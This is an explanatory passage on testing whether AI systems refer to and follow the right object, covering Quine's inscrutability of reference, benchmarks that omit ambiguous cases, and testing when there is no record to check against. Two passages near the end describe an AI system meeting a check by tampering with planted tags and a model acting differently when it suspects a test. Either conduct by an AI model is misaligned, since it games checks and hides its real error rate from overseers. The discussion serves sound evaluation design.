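Examining a model's activations doesn't obviously settle whether it refers to a cup or to an undetached part of one. A probe that labels activations "cup" would be just as accurate if the tester changed the label to "undetached cup part". But the difference has no practical effect, since a gripper that closes on an undetached part of the right cup is holding the right cup. Quine accepted that translation works well in practice, because people have good practical reasons to prefer "rabbit" to "undetached rabbit part".

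A test can't distinguish candidates that stay together throughout it and separate later. A cup and its sticker appear together in every video until someone peels the sticker off, and Alex's email address stays with Alex until Alex leaves the company. The tester can add another row to the table, but has to think of the right one, and no calculation shows that the table is complete.

### When there is no record to check against

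Sometimes nobody knows which object is the intended one, as with the identical cups that someone may have swapped while the robot was away. Similarly, a company with two old accounts under one name may not know whether they belong to one customer or two. Benchmarks tend to leave such cases out. The people who checked STEMO-Bench discarded any question in which an object's identity was unreliable. Its scores therefore describe cases in which people could identify the objects, and a system may do worse on the rest.

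This limit matters in practice because people often most want an automatic answer in cases that have no record. Testers can sometimes create the record in advance, for example by hiding a tag in each cup before the robot starts work, or by adding an invented customer to the database and seeing what happens to the account. But the tag and the account are also signals, and if the system can read or change them, it may learn to satisfy the check without following the object, as in measurement tampering.

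### When the model suspects a test

A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. This probably matters little for a shell game, where following the ball is the whole task, but it matters more for an agent with access to real accounts. For example, a directory with ten employees, two of them called Alex, looks artificial. An agent that notices this may ask which Alex the user means, but skip the question in a real office. The test would then underestimate the agent's error rate, and running more trials of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

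Testers can make the setting more realistic by copying a real directory and placing the ambiguous request among ordinary ones, but they still can't be sure that the model hasn't detected the test. A company can therefore also take a random sample of emails its agent has sent and ask each user who the email was meant for before showing them who received it.
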